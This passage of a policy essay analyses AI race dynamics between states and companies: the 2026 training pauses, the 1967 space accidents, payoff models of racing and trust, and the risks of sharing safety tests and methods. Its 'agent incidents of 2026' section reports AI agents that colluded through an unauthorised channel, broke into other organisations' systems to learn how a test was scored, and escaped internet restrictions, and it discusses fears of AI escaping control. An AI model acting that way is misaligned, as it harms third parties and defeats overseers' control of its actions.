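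Later in the year both leading companies paused anyway. In August OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after another incident. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, before announcing the six-week delay in November.

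*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If companies always cut safety when a rival is close, pauses like this six-week one should not have happened.

There are reasons not to make too much of these slowdowns. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked other organisations, when politicians were demanding explanations. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its November delay, but Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The blog also points out that Anthropic released new products ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not affect what it was selling. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, which a company would want to do even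 if it cared only about winning. Because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same months, neither lost much ground to the other.

A close rival seems to make companies unwilling to promise an open-ended pause, but it doesn't seem to stop them from accepting a delay of a few weeks. It is not known whether they would accept a six-month delay.

There is less evidence about states. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China. This shows how he defends his policy, but it does not prove that he would have accepted stricter rules without a Chinese rival. An administration that dislikes regulation might have opposed them anyway.

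### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The space race offers a historical test, because the United States and the Soviet Union both lost crews in 1967, less than three months apart, while competing to reach the Moon.

On 27 January, less than four weeks before the planned launch of Apollo 1, a fire in the spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA's review board concluded that an electrical fault had probably started it. The cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The board criticised the spacecraft's design and workmanship, and it found that the organisations in charge had not recognised the test as dangerous. It did not name competition with the Soviet Union as a cause in its findings.

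The evidence for haste comes from people who took part. In his memoir *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000), the NASA flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his staff that they were "too gung ho about the schedule". Rivalry had helped to set that schedule, since President Kennedy had promised a moon landing by the end of the decade to beat the Soviet Union. But NASA had used pure oxygen on all sixteen of its earlier crewed flights without a fire. That record made the danger easy to overlook, and a few more months might not have helped unless somebody had used them to question the use of pure oxygen.

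The signs of haste are clearer in the Soviet case. Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April, when the main parachute of Soyuz 1 stayed in its container and the reserve did not open properly. All three earlier attempts to fly the spacecraft uncrewed had gone badly. Ground controllers lost proper control of the first spacecraft, the second attempt ended in an explosion at the launch pad, and the third spacecraft came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes Soviet leaders pressing for a success. They had not sent anyone into space for two years, during which the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions.

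Even in this case, the link between the pressure and the death is not fully established. The parachute had opened on the third test flight, so another uncrewed flight might not have revealed the fault. According to engineers' later accounts, a manufacturing error left the inside of the container too rough for the parachute to slide out. Historians doubt the popular story that engineers listed 203 defects before the launch and that Komarov expected to die. The story rests mainly on the recollections of a former KGB officer.

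Rivalry between states is only one of several sources of haste. The commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 devoted a chapter of its report to schedule pressure, although NASA was not racing another country at the time. The Apollo fire, which was well known in Moscow, also did not stop the Soviet Union from launching Soyuz 1 three months later.

The accidents also bear on how much safety work delays a country in a race. Neither country launched another crew until October 1968, so each lost about a year and a half or more. The United States used the time to redesign its spacecraft and still reached the Moon first.

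### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training.

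The direct causes were technical. Training rewards a model for a high score, and some models learn to pursue the score in ways that nobody intended. The barriers around the tests also failed. Both problems can occur without haste. Showing that competition was responsible would require evidence that the companies knew about these weaknesses, or would have found them with more time, and that they went ahead because a rival was close. METR's findings about the agents' behaviour do not settle whether this happened.

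The September incident is some evidence against haste as the main explanation, because OpenAI had by then spent weeks strengthening its controls. Secure containment may just be difficult. Two competing companies would probably have similar failures if both were hurrying, but also if both used the same training methods, so the similarity is only weak evidence of haste.

Any haste is easier to connect with commercial competition than with China. OpenAI's nearest competitor was Anthropic, another American company. Karpf blames "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money, and Amodei also attributes the race to the bottom to commercial incentives. An agreement between the United States and China would leave those incentives in place unless it also bound the companies. Rivalry between the states could still matter indirectly, because American companies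 can cite it to oppose regulation that would slow all of them equally.

### Whom an accident would harm

Neither of the 1967 accidents hurt the other side. An AI accident could be similar. For example, if a faulty system shut down a country's own power grid, a rival might even benefit. The premise that accidents harm everyone holds for systems that spread or that nobody can stop.

The Hugging Face attack shows on a small scale how this can happen, because one company's test damaged another company that had no part in it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this guess. Neither such a botnet nor an AI system that had completely escaped human control would stop at national borders.

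For this reason, Rendall and colleagues argue, "no state has an interest in its rivals losing control" of superintelligence. They recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government can accept this argument and still take the risk, as it may think the danger is remote or fear defeat more. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism.

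### The case for racing

A government that accepts all four premises might still conclude that it should go faster. If a careless rival is going to race anyway, slowing down removes little of the risk and raises the chance that the rival finishes first, with no safeguards and with power over everyone else. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes this view. Anthropic shares part of it, insisting that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would also help safety, because the leader could use some of it for alignment work at the most dangerous moment.

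Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting although both would do better if neither did. They then lower two payoffs. They argue that racing against another racer is worth less than its supporters think because it makes many kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war, and that racing alone is worth less because a decisive advantage is hard to obtain. The table gives one state's payoffs before and after these changes.

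| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the lowered payoffs, racing does as well as holding back when the rival holds back, and better when the rival races, so a state that could not influence its rival would still have a reason to race.

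The argument therefore depends on influence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do say that a rival is substantially less likely to race if one holds back oneself. Let *r* be the probability that the rival races if the state races, and *q* the probability that it races if the state holds back. With the lowered payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2*r* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better when

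*q* < 2*r*/3.

If American racing made China certain to race, restraint would be the better choice for the United States as long as it brought the probability of China racing below two thirds. With the original payoffs, that probability would have to fall below one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these thresholds are illustrations. Still, they show that restraint can make sense even for a state that thinks its rival will probably race. The evidence about China matters so much because a government already determined to race would not respond to American restraint.

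Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race whatever happened, a case they consider unrealistic. One uncertainty they mention is that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. Even if it is, the right choice would depend on how much danger a second racer adds. Joining the race would add little if one reckless state would probably cause a disaster by itself, but a lot if that state would slow down once nobody was close behind.

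A state can also try to change its rival's choice by deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time. But progress in algorithms would continue outside the large data centres, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project could start a nuclear war. They prefer international agreements that both sides can verify.

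Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead has a similar weakness. Rendall and colleagues object that it assumes both that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first and that the American government would then use its lead for safety work.

Amodei tries to both keep the lead and slow down. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek whatever agreements with authoritarian states they can verify. According to The New Indian Express, he combines this with tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, so that the American lead grows while American companies slow down. Chips are the obvious tool for a company that wants both. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, had called access to advanced chips the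 most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The New Indian Express sees a tension in the plan, which asks China to cooperate while trying to push it further behind. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader is willing to pause but the trailing state uses the pause to catch up. In that model, the problem goes away when the trailing state becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its supply of chips does not solve it.

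Another difficulty is that, by Amodei's own estimates, the American lead alone is too short to give the United States the time it needs. He wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but in November he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that an agreement with China is therefore probably unavoidable. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

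## What a state gives away by sharing safety codes and tests

A government that refuses to slow down its own AI companies may still want its rival to have fewer accidents. It could share danger thresholds, tests or training methods with that rival. But a state cannot take back knowledge it has shared, and much of what makes AI safer also makes it more capable or more useful as a weapon.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks for a state that works on safety with a rival. The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It may help the rival more than it helps the state itself. It may expose other secrets, since estimating what AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The rival may also use the work to do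 harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software both sides rely on.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, also warns that better safety measures, or "seatbelts and brakes", might encourage Chinese organisations to move faster with AI. An army is more likely to adopt AI it can control, which would make China a stronger competitor. If the AI were only slightly safer and still unreliable, it could also set off a military crisis.

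China's researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up. It does not consider that Chinese systems would be more dangerous during those months, while China worked out the safety methods by itself. Much safety research is already public. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-authors.

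### The locks on nuclear weapons

The usual precedent for helping a rival with safety is the permissive action link, a lock against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An early type was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). Some American officers resisted the locks because they feared a malfunction in a crisis.

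In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in general terms at a public conference in Michigan. Around the same time, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's history *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), give two reasons this was possible. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

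The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact like that between American and Soviet specialists. Other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to offer Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons and decided against it, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). Accounts give different but compatible reasons. The NZ Herald, summarising the investigation, reported that some officials feared Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn mentioned legal restrictions. RAND says policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had firmer control over them. American locks had also become more elaborate since 1962, which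 probably made them harder to explain safely. The United States did give Pakistan other kinds of help with nuclear security.

Dawn reported that Pakistanis suspected American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the New York Times report distorted and exaggerated, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). Even so, the suspicion shows that a state receiving safety technology has to worry about backdoors just as much as the state sharing it.

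The analogy with AI fails in an important respect. A lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power, and engineers can design it separately from the explosive, but training an AI model to follow instructions affects almost everything the model does and makes it more useful for nearly any purpose. No one yet has a finished equivalent of the lock for AI either. Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful.

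The two cases are closer than they look in another respect, because a safety device can change what its owner dares to do without changing the weapon's power. The locks allowed the United States to spread its weapons more widely across Europe while keeping control of them, and American officials worried that the extra control would make Pakistan less cautious.

If RAND is right about the value of earlier contact, the United States and China should start talking well before they have anything to share. But such contact can lapse. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, and rivalry has since derailed official engagement in that field. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that it and two Chinese bodies held expert talks there in July 2026.

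### What a rival would learn

Terms and danger thresholds are the least sensitive things to share. A definition of "loss of control", or a limit on how well a model may carry out cyberattacks, shows a rival what a government worries about without explaining how to build anything. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends talks on terminology because the two countries approach AI risks with different concepts. The main danger in sharing terms and thresholds is political, because states tend to push for standards that suit their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that favour Chinese firms, though they consider Chinese misuse of standard-setting the exception.

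Incident reports give away more, because a description of how a system failed can show an attacker how to make it fail again. A government can reduce this risk by reporting the event at once and holding back the technical details until its developers have fixed the fault. Reporting also protects the country that reports. Xiao warns that a rival could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, and that AI systems act so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was. The United States might learn from China on incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

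The risk of sharing a test method depends on which part a state shares. The software that runs a test is fairly harmless, and AISI already offers its own, Inspect, to everyone. The tasks can be more dangerous. A developer could use a set of cyberattack problems to train its model in cyberattacks, or just use the scores to check whether its training was working. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can contain specialist knowledge about weapons, but a test for biased or false statements reveals little that a rival could turn into a weapon.

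Testers also need techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, because otherwise they would underestimate the danger. A rival that learned a new technique could use it to improve its models as well as its tests. For example, language models did much better at many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

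Test results contain less know-how but more military intelligence. Detailed results for an unreleased model would show a rival how large the gap between their models was and which attacks the unreleased model could already carry out. A short statement that a model had stayed below an agreed threshold would reveal much less and could be safer to share than the biological test it was based on.

Keeping results secret also has a downside. Race models differ on whether states behave more safely when they know each other's capabilities, but one recent model supports openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that face a shared risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. When the firms hide their capabilities from each other, it is harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

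Training methods that make models obedient are among the most dual-use knowledge. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get better ratings. This works whatever the raters prefer. RAND observes that a developer could use it to teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. The method also makes models more helpful, which is one reason companies adopted it.

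Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, can help a rival less directly. RAND reports that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, who are short of chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safer designs can instead reduce performance, although developers may sometimes find one that improves both safety and performance. Methods that reduce performance are the safest to share with a rival, but the rival may have little interest in using them.

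Access to the models themselves reveals the most. Even an outsider who can only ask a model questions may use the answers to train a competing one, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing. A tester with deeper access could look for weaknesses in the model or tamper with the systems around it. Someone with a copy of the weights would have the model itself. Washington has asked that models be withheld even from British testers, who work for an ally.

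The developer of an open-weight model has already taken this last step, so it gives away nothing more. American institutes could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking Beijing for anything, while Chinese institutes cannot examine the closed American models in the same way. The American side would therefore give away more under an agreement to exchange access, even if the terms were the same for both sides.

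### Ratings for four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues are 22 researchers at universities and institutes in Britain, North America and France. They first looked at why rivals had cooperated on earlier technologies and at how Americans and Chinese already work together on AI. They then considered areas of technical safety work in which others had proposed cooperation or in which it had already begun. For each area, they discussed how their four risks might arise and rated each risk.

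The four areas are verification (ways to check claims about AI systems and hardware), protocols (written codes and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests).

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
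| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are well suited to sharing because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is almost as suitable because the parties can agree in advance which facts to check, so an inspection need not reveal anything else. The main risks are that an inspector learns more than agreed or that one side plants a backdoor to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. They consider cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations harder, but do not advise governments against it.

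RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues, and thinks the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and stick to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Both would allow cooperation on written codes, but they differ on verification. Verification is technical, but Bucknall and colleagues say it need not make anyone's AI more capable.

The ratings are judgements based on argument, not measurements of how much a rival has gained from past cooperation. All the authors list Western institutions, and a Chinese group might have rated the risk of backdoors differently. The four areas leave out training methods, where safety and capability overlap most, so the lack of any rating above "moderate" is weak evidence about safety research as a whole. The ratings also date from April 2025, and models have since become much better at cyberattacks, so a cyber test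 would probably deserve a higher rating now.

The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation to later research. A government has to weigh those benefits against the risks. It might reasonably accept a moderate risk for a test that could reveal a model about to escape control, but refuse even a minimal risk for a declaration that changes nothing.

### How safety research can turn into speed

If researchers found a cheap way to make AI systems safer and told every company and government about it, the systems in use several years later could still be as dangerous as before. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that shows how this could happen. Developers can give up some safety for more performance, so a discovery that makes a given system safer also lets them build a more powerful one with the old level of risk.

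People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. This usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. But Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition between AI developers can lead them to take enough extra risk to cancel all of it.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) expresses the trade-off in a formula for the safety *s* that a developer achieves:

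s = A × X^α × p^(−θ).

Here X is what the developer spends on safety, p is the performance of its system, and A and α describe how much safety the spending buys. If θ is greater than 0, safety becomes more expensive as performance rises. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a fixed budget buys.

A simplified race with invented numbers shows how competition uses up a discovery. Two states each choose a performance p, and each state's chance of winning is its share of the total. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability p/K, where K is higher when safety knowledge is better. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and any other outcome is worth 0. The first state's expected payoff is

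p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − p₁/K).

In equilibrium, both states choose p = K/3. If K is 300, they choose a performance of 100 and the chance of disaster is 33%. A state that then added 1% to its performance would raise its chance of winning by about 0.5% in relative terms, but its chance of avoiding a disaster would fall by the same proportion, so it has no reason to go faster.

Suppose safety researchers double K to 600 and share their results with both states. If performance stayed at 100, the risk would fall to 17%. But an extra 1% of performance now reduces a state's chance of avoiding a disaster by only 0.2%, while it still improves the chance of winning by about 0.5%. Both states therefore raise performance to 200, which brings the risk back to 33%. They end up with more powerful systems, but neither is safer and each still has an even chance of winning.

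The result changes if performance has a ceiling, a level beyond which further improvement is too expensive. With a ceiling of 150, the states still use an increase in K from 300 to 450 entirely to go faster. Beyond that they cannot go faster, so better safety knowledge reduces the risk, to 25% when K is 600 and to 17% when it is 900. A small advance in safety may therefore leave the risk unchanged even when a large one would reduce it.

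Modeling Cooperation points out that safety improvements may be most useful to developers who care little about safety, because they already push performance to its limit and can't go any faster. Careful developers have held some performance back, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to use it. If Chinese companies are close to their limit because they lack chips, they might gain less speed from a shared safety method than American companies would. The exception would be a method that also made better use of scarce chips, since it would raise that limit. Modeling Cooperation admits that the model leaves out the possibility that safety improvements encourage research that raises the limit.

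In one version of the model, a safety improvement even increases total risk, but this requires special assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely in practice. The more ordinary result, in which competitors use up some or all of the benefit, is plausible but theoretical. It suggests that a state sharing a safety method should also ask what would stop both sides from using the gain to move faster. It does not imply that safety research is useless.

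### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes an approach that requires less sharing, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own country's systems safer because this serves its national security, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would be a bonus, since he thinks they are probably impossible for now. He made the proposal in July 2026, before Washington and Beijing promised their latest exchanges on AI.

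In this approach, talks between the two countries allow limited exchanges about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and they show each side what the other is doing about safety. Sheehan expects that without such information, leaders on both sides will assume the other has given up on safety in order to win. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some reason to take this seriously, because players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. A government that wrongly believed its rival was reckless might respond in the same way.

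Sheehan considers trust between the two powers unrealistic at this point, and also unnecessary, and does not want either side to take the other's word. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", a detailed technical conversation can show whether they have thought about it and know how to test for it. This gives the Americans grounds for confidence in the officials' understanding, if not in their intentions. Xiao proposes similar first steps, including exchanges on safety tests and joint or parallel exercises, but hopes they will gradually rebuild a minimum of trust.

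He also opposes using the talks to trade looser American chip controls for Chinese promises of more safety work. He argues that a government that treats safety as a concession will not make the sustained effort the problem requires, and that the United States should walk away if such a trade is all Beijing wants. But he thinks the United States could learn from China's experience with registering and testing models, without copying rules that conflict with free speech.

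Sheehan's rule of thumb for technical exchanges is that a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The safety-performance trade-off complicates this, because a competitor can use the extra safety to increase performance. In the simplified race, a method that cut the risk by a quarter at a given level of performance would allow both states to increase performance by a third before the risk returned to 33%. The 2% counts only the capability that the method adds directly, and even that is difficult to measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing such trade-offs under conditions as close as possible to real use, which a government could do with its own models but not easily with a rival's.

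Another objection to the proposal as a whole is that a state acting in its own interest has too little reason to be careful when part of the damage would fall on other countries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats this external harm as a separate problem from the contest for the prize. Even if each government followed its own interest perfectly, it could accept more risk than the two would choose together. Talks may correct mistakes about what the other side is doing, but they don't change this incentive.

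The talks could also reveal that the other side really is cutting corners on safety, or that it is closer behind than anyone had thought. In some race models, either discovery would make a government less careful. If the race becomes intense enough, the talks may stop when Sheehan's approach is most needed. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

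Like Sheehan, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that the United States and China can compete and cooperate at the same time, and they reject a simple rule of sharing everything about safety and nothing about capabilities. But they think the two countries will have to go beyond parallel action and agree on commitments that each can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They urged Washington to act before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.

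## What it means to trust a government with a safety standard

No verification method catches every violation, so a government that joins an AI safety agreement has to estimate how likely its rival is to comply. Trust here means one state's estimate of how likely another is to follow a rule that it could break.

Trust in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the rule. A government might be 90% sure a rival will report an accident that everyone can see, but only 30% sure it will report one inside a secret laboratory.

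### How much trust an agreement needs

Suppose two states have agreed on a safety standard. Each must decide whether to keep to it or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The rival keeps to the standard | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps to the standard | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

Let *t* be the state's trust in its rival. Keeping to the standard is worth 3*t*. Racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. The state therefore does at least as well by keeping to the standard when

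3*t* ≥ 1 + *t*, which means *t* ≥ 1/2.

Being cheated might be worth −5 instead of 0, perhaps because the state expects the winner to dominate it. Keeping to the standard is then worth 3*t* − 5(1 − *t*), and trust has to reach 6/7, or about 86%, for that to be the better choice. A government with 70% trust in its rival in both cases should keep to the standard in the first and race in the second.

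In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on why peaceful states can end up in conflict, Jervis (1978) analyses a game of this kind called the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will leave too.

Jervis thinks the main obstacle to cooperation is the harm a state would suffer if it were cheated. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was relaxed about disturbances on the continent because it was an island and could deal with an aggressor late, while Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait. Americans disagreed similarly about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would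 be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. There is now a dispute over whether a small lead in AI would be decisive, and a government that thinks it would be needs more trust in its rivals before it can accept an agreement.

Trust only helps if the other side would rather cooperate than cheat. If cheating a safe partner were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better by racing however much it trusted its rival. The two sides could still cooperate if they met repeatedly. Suppose each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another, and both sides race for good once either has cheated. Keeping to the standard is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while cheating is worth 4 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). A state therefore gains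 nothing by cheating if *d* is at least 1/3. The threat of racing deters cheating only if each side notices when the other cheats. It also fails if a government believes AI will soon settle the contest permanently, because it then expects no later rounds in which its rival could punish it.

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that cooperation of this second kind rests on fear of punishment and has little to do with trust. He defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it. This is narrower than the probability *t*, since a state that prefers cooperation may still race because it fears that its rival will. Kydd argues that a state can show it is trustworthy by making a sacrifice that an aggressive state would not accept. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its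 forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without demanding anything in return. In Kydd's account, a leader who planned to expand would not have taken such steps, so they eventually convinced even suspicious Americans. A speech in favour of AI safety is weak evidence because it requires little sacrifice.

### Liking, shared interests and inspection

A government can like an ally and still doubt that the ally's regulators could stop a large company, and it can rely on a rival it dislikes to keep a rule that the rival would lose by breaking. Some negotiators think only interests matter. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, as saying that the real question was "not whether we trust him" but whether an agreement could leave both sides better off.

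Shared interests are necessary, but the stag hunt shows that they aren't enough. All the hunters most want to catch the stag, but they can still go home without it. Jervis notes that one hunter might doubt another who also wants the stag, because the other might misunderstand the situation, lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or distrust someone else in the group. Governments can fail in all these ways. In particular, a government that sincerely wants safe AI may be unable to control its own developers.

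A government may also fail to consider cooperation at all. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared the possible results of building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, but left out the case in which neither did, which would have saved both countries the money.

So far, trust has been a conclusion drawn from a rival's interests and conduct. Rathbun (2011) argues in *Before Hegemony* that it also comes from generalized trust, an ideological belief about how trustworthy others are in general. The usual theory is that leaders build international institutions to overcome distrust, but Rathbun argues that leaders with generalized trust build them because they already trust. If he is right, two officials with the same intelligence reports could reach very different values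 of *t*. Their temperaments would help explain what they do, but would not be evidence of whether the rival was reliable.

Verification reduces the need for trust but can't replace it entirely. Jervis points out that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a state won't become aggressive later. But inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning, which makes being cheated less damaging.

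He also recommends dividing a large bargain into small ones, and the game shows how much this can help. Take the version in which being cheated costs 5, and split it into ten equal stages, so that every payoff is a tenth as large. After each stage both states see what the other did. Assume that the rival is either reliable, in which case it stays safe until the other side races, or a cheat that races from the start. A state that begins safely earns 3 in total with a reliable rival. With a cheat, it loses 0.5 in the first stage and then races, earning 0.9 over the other nine, for a total of 0.4. A state that races from the start earns 1.1 with a reliable rival and 1 with a cheat. Starting safely is better when

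3*t* + 0.4(1 − *t*) ≥ 1.1*t* + (1 − *t*), which means *t* ≥ 0.24.

The trust needed falls from 86% to 24%. A cleverer cheat might behave well for nine stages, but could exploit its partner only in the tenth. The method works only if no single stage is decisive, so it suits incident reports and exchanges of test methods better than a promise not to build superintelligence.

### Whether democracies make better promises

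If some kinds of government keep their word more often than others, a rival could start from a higher or lower value of *t* before looking at any record. The best-known argument that democracies are more credible comes from James Fearon's article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces a political penalty at home, which Fearon called audience costs. He suggested that this penalty is generally larger for democratic leaders, because voters can remove them, so their threats are more believable.

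Charles Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), argued that democracies are easier to make agreements with because they debate policy in the open, where foreigners can follow it. Their constitutions make some commitments hard to undo, and new governments usually inherit the treaties of old ones. If an American or British agency secretly stopped applying an agreed AI safety test, an employee could tell a newspaper and a legislator could demand the documents. An official who tried either in China or Russia would run a much greater personal risk.

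Some evidence supports this view. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other states to break military alliances when war came. She also found that major powers were more likely to break them than minor powers, presumably because they can bear the consequences more easily. All four governments considered here are major powers.

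Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, replied to Fearon that many autocrats also have an audience, made up of party leaders, generals and other elites who can remove them. The Soviet leadership dismissed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and his colleagues' complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Weeks examined how states responded when others threatened or used force against them, and found that most types of autocracy seemed about as credible as democracies. The main exceptions were personalist regimes, in which the ruler controls appointments and the security services so thoroughly that nobody can easily punish him. Whether a ruler still answers to anyone is therefore a better guide to credibility than the label "autocracy", and this can change during one ruler's time in office.

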